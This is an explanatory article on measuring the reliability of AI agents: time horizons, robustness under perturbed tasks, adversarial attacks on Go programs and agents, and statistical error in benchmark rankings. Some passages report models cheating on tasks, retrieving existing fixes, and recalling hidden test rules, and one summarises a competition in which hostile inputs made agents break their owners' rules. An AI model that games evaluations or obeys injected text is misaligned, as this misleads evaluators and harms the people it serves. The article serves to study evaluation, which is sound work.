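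The curve can also distort the horizons because it has only two adjustable numbers, h and β, so its shape can't be adjusted separately for very short and very long tasks. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results are strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve too shallow, which pushed the 50% figure up and the 80% figure down. Applied to the altered results, the same calculation gives a 99% horizon of nearly four minutes instead of 19 seconds. This extrapolation is too sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks to be of much use as a measurement.

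### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task requires. Then its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

success rate = 0.5^(t / h).

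This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table below applies both curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The METR column uses the slope for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
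| 90% | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |

If an agent's failure rate stayed constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon would be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the fitted 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. In 2026, after other analyses had also favoured a falling failure rate, Ord wrote that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that their rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

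Zhao shows that the second half of this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half of all tasks, and with every 100 hours on the other half. Within each group, its failure rate is constant over time. Averaged over all tasks, it succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47.1% of nine-hour tasks and 46.7% of ten-hour tasks. The agent appears to fail in 25% of runs during the first hour and in less than 1% during the tenth, but only because it has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks by then.

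METR's data fit this explanation, since a given model's success rate varies widely among tasks of similar length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if tasks of equal length were equally hard for a given model. According to Zhao, a curve as shallow as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 is compatible with a failure rate that rises, falls or stays constant during a task.

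Measuring accuracy step by step within each run is a better way to settle the question. In the longer runs that Mittal examined, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Those runs used older models on artificial tasks, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for leading agents on METR's tasks.

### How precise the estimates are

The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. It is this wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. Metavert counts only five tasks of 16 hours or more among the 228, and METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. If an agent passes most of the longest tasks, evaluators can't tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to 50%. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate for Claude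 Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, pointed out that the original test had just 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the horizons of that year's leading models fell.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times are expert estimates, because METR had no usable measurements for those tasks. The share is far higher among long tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, people had been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR found that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks with the longest estimates are therefore likely to take less time than estimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

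Reasonable changes to the analysis mostly lower the figure for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Change | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None (METR's corrected figure) | 12.0 hours |
| Undo METR's March 2026 correction of a fitting error | about 14.5 hours |
| Give all models a curve of the same steepness | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | about 7.6 hours |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | about 7.2 hours |

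The drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in which the agent improves a machine-learning program. That could suggest contamination, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of work in general. All the figures in the table fall within the confidence interval. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

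The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Metavert reports that METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. METR's reviewers had earlier judged that at least 16% of other models' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

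Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. In October 2026, the newest model with a figure in METR's data file was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 17.4 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

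These figures don't apply to other kinds of work. In a separate comparison, METR found that models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks done through a computer's graphical interface than on software and research tasks, partly because the models misread the screen.

### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in October 2026, when they reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, and used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time.

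Difficulty for the models rose steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did. The improvement came largely from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the reanalysis changes past estimates more than current ones. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them to human time, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, so the rapid progress is not a product of the straight-line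 assumption.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, found a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time that explained 81% of the variation on METR's earlier set of 170 tasks. The relationship could still be flat in places, because a line can fit well over a range from seconds to many hours and still be wrong in one part of it. Nobody knows whether tasks of 100 hours or more would follow the same line, since METR's set has none.

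### Whether 50% is a misleading threshold

An obvious objection to the headline figure is that few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR agrees that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over 12-hour tasks. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to detect. The 80% horizon is closer to what such a buyer needs, and it can rank models differently:

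| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% horizon is only four minutes longer. Its 50% horizon is also much longer than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is shorter. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither ranking is certain, but the 50% column alone would lead a reader to expect a much larger improvement in reliable work than the 80% column shows.

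METR replies that the choice of threshold hardly affects the trend. In its original paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. If both keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon will reach any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. With a sixfold gap and the more recent doubling time of about 129 days, that delay is log₂ 6 × 129 ≈ 333 days, or about 11 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

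This helps someone judge how fast AI is improving, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to delegate today, who needs to know how long the horizons are now. The two trends are also not independent evidence, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve for each model. If every model's curve had the same steepness, the ratio between the horizons would be constant, so both would grow at exactly the same rate whatever happened to reliability on short tasks.

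Repeated runs provide a more direct check. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that found the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Averaged over models, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The gap is fairly small because a model that succeeds at a task once often succeeds again. The 50% horizon may therefore be too pessimistic for a task the agent has already completed. A long record of success on other tasks of the same length would be better evidence for a user with a new task.

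Even the trend is a poor guide to when agents will complete 12-hour tasks with 99% reliability. Suppose horizons keep doubling every 129 days and the gaps between horizons at different success rates stay fixed. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is 19 seconds, so reaching 12 hours would take about 11 doublings, or almost four years. If the failure rate is instead assumed to be constant, the 99% horizon starts at ten minutes and would need about six doublings, or a little over two years.

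## Tests under changed and adversarial conditions

Benchmarks usually keep task conditions the same from run to run. In ordinary use, customers phrase requests differently, websites change their layout, and some people want the agent to fail. Researchers may test an agent under natural variation, deliberately change one condition, or search for the change that harms performance most. An agent can do well on one of these tests and fail another completely.

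### Average success and the worst variant

Suppose customers ask an airline's AI agent to move a flight to 4 March 2027, and they write the date in ten ways. The agent always succeeds with nine of them. It always books the wrong day when the date is written "4.III.2027", with the month in Roman numerals, as some people in central Europe write it. Its success rate averages 90% across the ten formats but is 0% on the worst one.

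Which figure matters depends on who chooses the variant. If customers simply write dates as they normally do, the measure is

success under the new mix = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀,

where pᵢ is the success rate with style i and wᵢ is the share of customers who use it. If one customer in 1,000 uses Roman numerals, the agent succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the airline opens an office in a country where 30% of customers do, success there is 70%, although the agent is the same.

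When an evaluator changes one thing on purpose, the usual measure is

robustness ratio = success rate with the change / success rate without it.

With "4 March 2027" as the original wording, the ratio is 0 for Roman numerals and 1 for every other style. An opponent who may choose any of the ten styles will choose the one that fails, so for adversarial conditions the measure is

worst-case success = the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀,

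which is 0%.

The minimum score is meaningful only for a stated set of allowed changes, because an opponent who could delete the whole request would bring any agent down to 0%. The measured minimum can be too high if the search misses the worst variant. It can also be too low because of bad luck in a few runs, as can the scores on an agent's lowest-scoring tasks, so evaluators need to test the apparent worst case again with fresh runs.

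Natural variation is the hardest of these to test in advance, because evaluators have to guess what conditions the agent will face. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to book flights on Delta's website that must then use Frontier's, which has different pricing, seat selection and payment steps. They suggest that developers could eventually guarantee success on, say, 80% of airline websites without human help. An airline would still have to check whether the agent worked on its own site.

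### What evaluators change

Evaluators can change almost any part of a task:

| What changes | Example | What a competent agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Synonyms, or sentences in another order | The same work |
| Data format | A date in Roman numerals | Read it correctly |
| Tool names | A hyphen in a name that had none | Find the name that works |
| Faults | A tool times out or returns half a result | Try again or find another way |
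| Requirements | All file names must be in lowercase | Follow the new rule |
| Starting state | The project's code differs from the original | Look before editing |

Some tests also vary the strength of the change. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) starts with synonyms, then adds reordered sentences and distracting text, and finally adds paraphrases and corrections. It also makes tool calls fail at three rates, from 5% to 30%. This helps distinguish an agent whose success declines gradually from one that copes with mild changes but whose success drops sharply under stronger ones. In the Princeton study, most agents handled tool faults well, but some did worse on reworded questions. The study did not test changes such as new versions of a tool's interface or shifting document layouts, which Rabanser and colleagues list as gaps.

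### Is the variant fair?

A lower score on a variant counts against the agent only if the variant is solvable and the agent has what it needs to solve it. The simplest check is to run two solutions through the new grader. A correct solution to the variant should pass, and a solution to the old version should fail if the requirements have changed.

A correct solution can pass these checks even when the task is unfair, because its author knew things the instructions leave out. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) looked for tests that depend on names or file paths the agent cannot infer. In SWE-Milestone, the set of connected software tasks, 25 of 98 milestones had at least one such test. Parts of the code that depended on such a name failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that didn't. When Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, the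 tests for that part no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases.

If the original test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the project's real code may still pass. If an evaluator then changes the name in an altered version of the task, again without stating it, that model will fail, both because it isn't told the name and because its memory no longer helps.

The evaluator also has to keep the final problem the same. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does this in a test of whether agents can respond to corrections. The agent either has the right information from the start or gets an earlier version and then an explicit correction partway through. The final target, permitted actions and scoring are identical in both conditions, so a difference in score reflects how the agent handles the correction. The agent may have to reread a source or redo a calculation, and the test counts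 that extra work by design.

None of this ensures that a variant is as hard as the original. To check, evaluators could compare people's success rates and completion times on both versions, or test models not previously exposed to either. Human testing is expensive, so many evaluators use another language model to review the changes. A model can detect a missing file or a contradiction, but its review is weak evidence that two tasks are equally difficult.

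### Twelve changes to each task

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, tested ten models on 50 tasks. Half came from APEX-Agents and cover investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The other half came from Toolathlon and require tools across several software applications. The researchers made 12 variants of every task. Each variant removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, notes from earlier work, or the tool descriptions. A language model then checked that the goal was unchanged and that the agent could still reach it.

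In one banking task, the researchers edited the agent's notes to remove a ratio for valuing the buyer. The correct answer was still $5,871.6 million, but the agent now had to get the ratio by asking a simulated user. It is fair to expect this of an agent, though it adds a step.

All ten models did worse on the variants of both sets. These are the results for six of them:

| | APEX-Agents, original | Changed | Ratio | Toolathlon, original | Changed | Ratio |
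|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 0.94 | 34.0 | 29.7 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 0.84 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 0.96 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 0.53 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 0.98 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 0.73 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 0.44 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 0.78 | 25.0 | 18.4 | 0.74 |

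DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the best original score on APEX-Agents but loses almost half of it when the tasks are changed. A buyer who looked only at the original scores would choose it over GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 33.6 points higher on the changed tasks. The models lose more points on APEX-Agents (an average of 15.3, compared with 6.6 on Toolathlon), but they lose a larger share of their original score on Toolathlon.

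A high ratio can also come from a low starting point. Kimi K3 has the best ratio on APEX-Agents, but it scored only 40 on the original tasks, far below the 68 of its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. Bad luck on just 25 original tasks, or a poor fit with the scaffold, could have lowered that score and made the model look robust. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.96 may also overstate its robustness, because the researchers had this same model choose what to change in each task, and it might have favoured changes it handles well.

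More capable models tended to lose less, but the relationship was weak and, with ten models, not statistically clear. A model's ratio on one set of tasks also barely predicted its ratio on the other.

The average over 12 kinds of change hides specific weaknesses, as an average over tasks does. For the five models with detailed results on both sets, removing information from the user's request hurt performance on Toolathlon far more than any other change. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of change had similarly large effects, with errors in the written procedures hurting performance slightly more than the others.

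Changes that caused no error message could be especially harmful. Rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, probably because the tool still ran and the agent had no sign that it had misunderstood the tool. Xu and colleagues also read the records of 30 failed runs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on changed versions of 13 tasks it had completed in their original form. In these runs, the agent rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on without checking.

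Success rates also don't measure how much text a model processes to complete a task. The model Hunyuan-3-High processed 73% more text on average in successful runs on changed tasks than in successful runs on the originals. The median was almost the same, so a few very long runs account for the increase.

### MaxxBench

In *MaxxBench*, Lo and Lo (2026) tested whether agents that do well on familiar programming tasks can adapt when those tasks change. They started from 89 tasks in DeepSWE, changed either the requirements or the starting code, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. One change required lowercase file names. Many agents' scores fell sharply.

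*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reproduced the comparison with two models, running both versions of the 89 tasks in the same harness. It ran each original task four times and each altered task twice.

| | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points | 0.82 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points | 0.81 |

With 89 tasks, each drop could be off by several points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain two drops of this size. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, improving on them without a matching gain in general ability.

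A model could have simply memorised DeepSWE solutions, but the benchmark's design makes this less likely than it was for SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve had the 113 tasks written from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, so a model couldn't have learned the fixes from those projects' histories. It could still have learned them from copies of the benchmark, since Lo and Lo were able to get the tasks and rewrite their solutions, or it could have practised on imitations of the tasks.

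### Memorisation or added difficulty

A drop between original and altered tasks combines the benefit of having seen the original with any difficulty that the change adds. One way to separate them is to make the same kind of change to tasks that the model can't have seen:

effect of familiarity = drop on familiar tasks − drop on unfamiliar tasks.

If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost nine points on new tasks after similar changes, familiarity would account for only 4.3 points of its 13.3-point drop. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they disguised the SWE-bench projects, and they found no drop on newer tasks. Their result doesn't apply to MaxxBench, because they renamed and rearranged code without changing the agent's task, while MaxxBench adds requirements that can mean more work.

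The reproduction has no such comparison, so nobody can say with any confidence how much of the 13.3- and 15.8-point drops comes from memory of particular tasks. One result suggests that memory isn't the only cause. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for Terminal-Bench tasks, it included apparent rules from the hidden tests on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor. Yet it lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the altered DeepSWE tasks. Either both models had become similarly familiar with DeepSWE, or much of the drop has another cause.

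Habit is a likely cause. A model that has seen thousands of projects with a file called "README" may write that name even after reading that all names must be lowercase. It can make this mistake without having seen the task before. The failure matters just as much to a user who needs lowercase names, but to fix it, the model must follow instructions more closely, and removing test tasks from the training data wouldn't help.

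A larger drop in scores on harder tasks doesn't by itself show that models rely more on memory for those tasks. *BenchChecker* (2026), which attributes drops in bug-fixing scores to contamination, draws that conclusion after finding that the ten leading systems on Multi-SWE-bench lost about 20% of their success on easy bugs and 40% on medium ones. But a change that only made every task harder could produce the same pattern. If it halved the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), an 80% success rate would fall to 67%, a loss of about a sixth, while a 30% success rate would fall to 18%, a loss of about two fifths.

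A scaffold, like a model, can be fitted too closely to a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how developers who work on the same test for a long time adjust prompts, tools and time limits in response to failures. Its example is CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and the paper adds tasks from outside the original distribution to check for this overfitting. A lower score on those tasks could reflect scaffold settings that developers could change quickly.

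Some scores drop because the agent can no longer look up the answer. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes. After Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Neither harder tasks nor lost memorisation explains these drops, since the tasks and models were the same. Restricting internet access might have hindered some honest work too, but retrieval clearly accounts for a large part of the difference.

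### Superhuman Go programs and their opponents

The best-known example of adversarial testing comes from the board game Go. By 2022, the open-source program KataGo was far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. They had their program play a fixed version of KataGo repeatedly and kept what worked. The trained program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

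The adversarial program beat KataGo despite playing weakly enough to lose to ordinary amateurs. In its most effective strategy, it let KataGo build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat to these stones until it was too late to save them. A human player of moderate skill would normally notice the threat.

People could use the strategy too. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the winning games and then beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. The attack also beat other leading Go programs that the researchers hadn't trained it against, though less often, so the weakness wasn't just a result of how one program was trained.

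KataGo's developers added positions from these attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender over many rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a different one, in case the weakness came from the network's design. Some of the defended programs resisted the attacks they had trained on, but newly trained opponents beat all of them. Most of the reliable new attacks used variations of the same ring of stones.

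Defending a program against attacks is unusually easy in Go, because the rules never change, every position is fully visible, and the program can play millions of practice games against its attacker. Even so, the defended programs learned to counter particular attacks much better than they learned to handle surrounded groups in general. They would have looked safe in a test that repeated only old attacks.

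An ordinary rating wouldn't have revealed the problem. Ratings depend on games against opponents who try to play well. KataGo was superhuman against such opponents, who seldom build the positions it evaluates incorrectly.

### Agents and hostile inputs

Agents that read emails and web pages face a similar problem, because a stranger can write text meant to make the agent break its owner's rules. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reported on a public competition in which people tried to do this to 22 agents in 44 simulated workplaces. Just over 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about one in 30.

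An agent that fails about 3% of the time on average is still vulnerable, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent one-in-30 chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 29% after ten attempts and 97% after 100. These figures are only rough, because real attempts differ in quality and attackers learn from each other. When the organisers turned the strongest attempts into a benchmark, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. The agents were from early 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

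### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's cars only drive, but they have a long record of use in public, which agent benchmarks don't provide. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

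On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

Both results can be right, because the 82% measures success under the mix of conditions the cars met, and freeway construction closures make up very little of that mix. The incident wouldn't have changed the figure, because it involved no injury crash. A human driver who sees a closed road and a line of patrol cars knows to stop, so the failure was serious even though it did no harm this time.

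California's response was also too narrow to be a judgment of the cars as a whole. A week later, the cars were still running on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

### Should a rare worst case count against a system?

There is a good argument for ignoring worst cases that a system will hardly ever meet. People have worst cases too. Almost everyone is fooled by optical illusions, and many sensible adults fall for confidence tricks, but employers don't rate staff by their worst possible day. If Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries overall, keeping them off the road because they occasionally misread a closure could leave more people hurt. Similarly, KataGo's weakness doesn't matter to someone who wants a practice partner at Go.

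The argument works only while the worst case stays rare, and that depends on whether anyone gains by causing it. Suppose a fraudster can profit from the agent that misreads Roman numerals. If a share a of requests comes from people exploiting the fault, and the agent otherwise succeeds 99.9% of the time, then

overall success = (1 − a) × 99.9% + a × 0%.

If 5% of requests use the trick, the agent succeeds on about 95% of requests, and most of the failures are caused deliberately by people who gain from them. The old frequency of one request in 1,000 doesn't predict how common the trick will become once it is known. A company whose agent reads messages from strangers should therefore give much more weight to worst-case results than one whose agent sorts its own internal files.

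Copies of the same system also fail together. If one driver misunderstands a road closure, other drivers may still get it right, but all cars with the same software may make the same mistake there. Comparing these weaknesses to human ones understates the risk, because people differ from one another and an employee who falls for a trick can warn colleagues. A rare condition can therefore cause many failures at once, which an average over months of normal operation won't show.

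A wrong flight date is usually easy to correct, so the airline may only need to know the expected loss, including the cost of rebooking. A car that drives into a work site could kill someone, and one incident without injuries is too little evidence to treat such errors as harmless.

Worst cases can sometimes be removed without replacing the system. The airline could let customers pick the date from a calendar, so that no one types Roman numerals, and California kept Waymo's cars away from the roads where they had gone wrong. This works well for conditions that the owner can recognise and control, but less well against opponents, who will look for another weakness after the owner fixes the first, as the researchers who defended KataGo found.

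## What scores and rankings can support

Tests under changed or hostile conditions still end in a score, and any score from a limited list of tasks depends partly on which tasks happen to be on the list. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. If an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and succeeds on 70%, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 6.5 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors, or 13 points, in each direction, so the agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

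Running the same 50 tasks again may not help much. With n tasks and k runs of each,

variance of the score = (B + W / k) / n,

where B is the variance of success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error is the square root of this variance. More runs shrink the part due to W but do nothing about B. Take METR's tasks of about two hours, of which GPT-5 always completed a third and never completed another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, the 95% intervals are:

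| Test | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one run each | ±13.9 points |
| 50 tasks, six runs each | ±11.8 points |
| 50 tasks, unlimited runs | ±11.3 points |
| 300 tasks, one run each | ±5.7 points |

Six runs of 50 tasks take as many attempts as one run of 300 tasks, but give an interval twice as wide. Repetition is still the only way to measure consistency, and it matters more when results vary a lot between runs. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents between five and 20 minutes to find a published scientific model and use it, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies. In 42% of the configurations they tried, the agent finished in some of its five runs but not all. They concluded that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

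### Clustered errors and paired comparisons

A common mistake is to treat six runs of 50 tasks as 300 independent results. In the GPT-5 example, that would give an interval of ±5.7 points instead of the correct ±11.8. Averaging the runs on each task first, then calculating the standard error from the 50 averages, avoids this mistake. Statisticians call this clustering by task. Tasks that share a document or a software project should be treated as one cluster, because one error about the shared material may cause an agent to fail all of them.

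Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought these methods to language models. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for the same purpose, cites Miller as finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Even if all the results in a cluster agree, standard errors grow that much only when clusters average more than nine results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

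Comparing two agents is easier than measuring either one, provided they attempt the same tasks. Suppose agents F and G each attempt 100 tasks once:

| | G succeeds | G fails |
|---|---|---|
| F succeeds | 57 | 13 |
| F fails | 3 | 27 |

F scores 70% and G scores 60%. If they had attempted different sets of tasks, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 6.7 points,

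and the interval would run from −3 to 23 points. A paired comparison looks at the difference on each task, which is zero on the 84 tasks where the agents got the same result. The standard error falls to

√((0.16 − 0.1²) / 100) ≈ 3.9 points,

so the interval runs from about 2 to 18 points and F is clearly ahead. Pairing works because a hard task lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference between them.

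Averaging several runs helps more in a paired comparison than for a single score, because pairing cancels out the shared difficulty of the tasks and variation between runs then makes up more of the remaining error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses HumanEval, which has 164 problems, as an example. The score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about four points, but pairing and averaging together can reduce the standard error of a difference between models to one or two points.

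Leaderboards often print an error bar beside each score, and readers check whether the bars overlap. Agent F's interval is 61% to 79% and G's is 50% to 70%, so they overlap even though the paired comparison shows a difference between the agents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that, in general, no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing each agent's result on every task, so that readers can make paired comparisons themselves.

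### Generalizability theory

Standard errors of this kind treat the scaffold, the software around the model, as fixed. A reader who wants to know which model is better regardless of scaffold also needs to know how much the ranking depends on the scaffolds tested. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed for educational and psychological tests. They used 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index collection.

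The theory divides the variation in results according to its source. For a benchmark with t tasks and s scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = M / (M + MT / t + MS / s + E / (t × s)).

| Term | What varies | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Models' average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested | 1 |
| MT | How much a model's advantage depends on the task | 2 |
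| MS | How much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold | 1 |
| E | Everything else, including chance differences between runs | 4 |

The formula omits the effect of a task that is equally hard for every model, or a scaffold that helps every model equally, because neither changes the ranking. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. More exactly, reliability is the squared correlation between the models' measured standing and their standing averaged over all such tasks and scaffolds, so a reliability of 0.64 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

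With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the invented values give

1 / (1 + 2/50 + 1/2 + 4/100) = 1 / 1.58 ≈ 0.63.

Other designs give:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the number of tasks by ten adds only 0.03, because MS/s stays at one half however large t becomes. Extra tasks show more precisely how the models perform with these two scaffolds, but not how they would perform with a third. Ten tasks with ten scaffolds take the same 100 runs as the original design and give a much more reliable ranking of the models.

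A buyer who will use a particular model with a particular scaffold has an easier question. For that buyer, an advantage that depends on the scaffold is a real advantage of the product. The variation between scaffolds (S) and the MS term therefore move to the useful side of the formula:

reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E) / t),

where ST is how much a scaffold's advantage depends on the task. If S is 0.5 and ST is 2, then 50 tasks give 2.5 / 2.66 ≈ 0.94. More tasks can bring this figure as close to 1 as anyone wants.

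### How reliable current rankings are

Hardy and colleagues estimated these reliabilities for each of the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which provided 29,923 of the runs. They counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate model. Here are five of the nine:

| Benchmark | Ranking model–scaffold pairs | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
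| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

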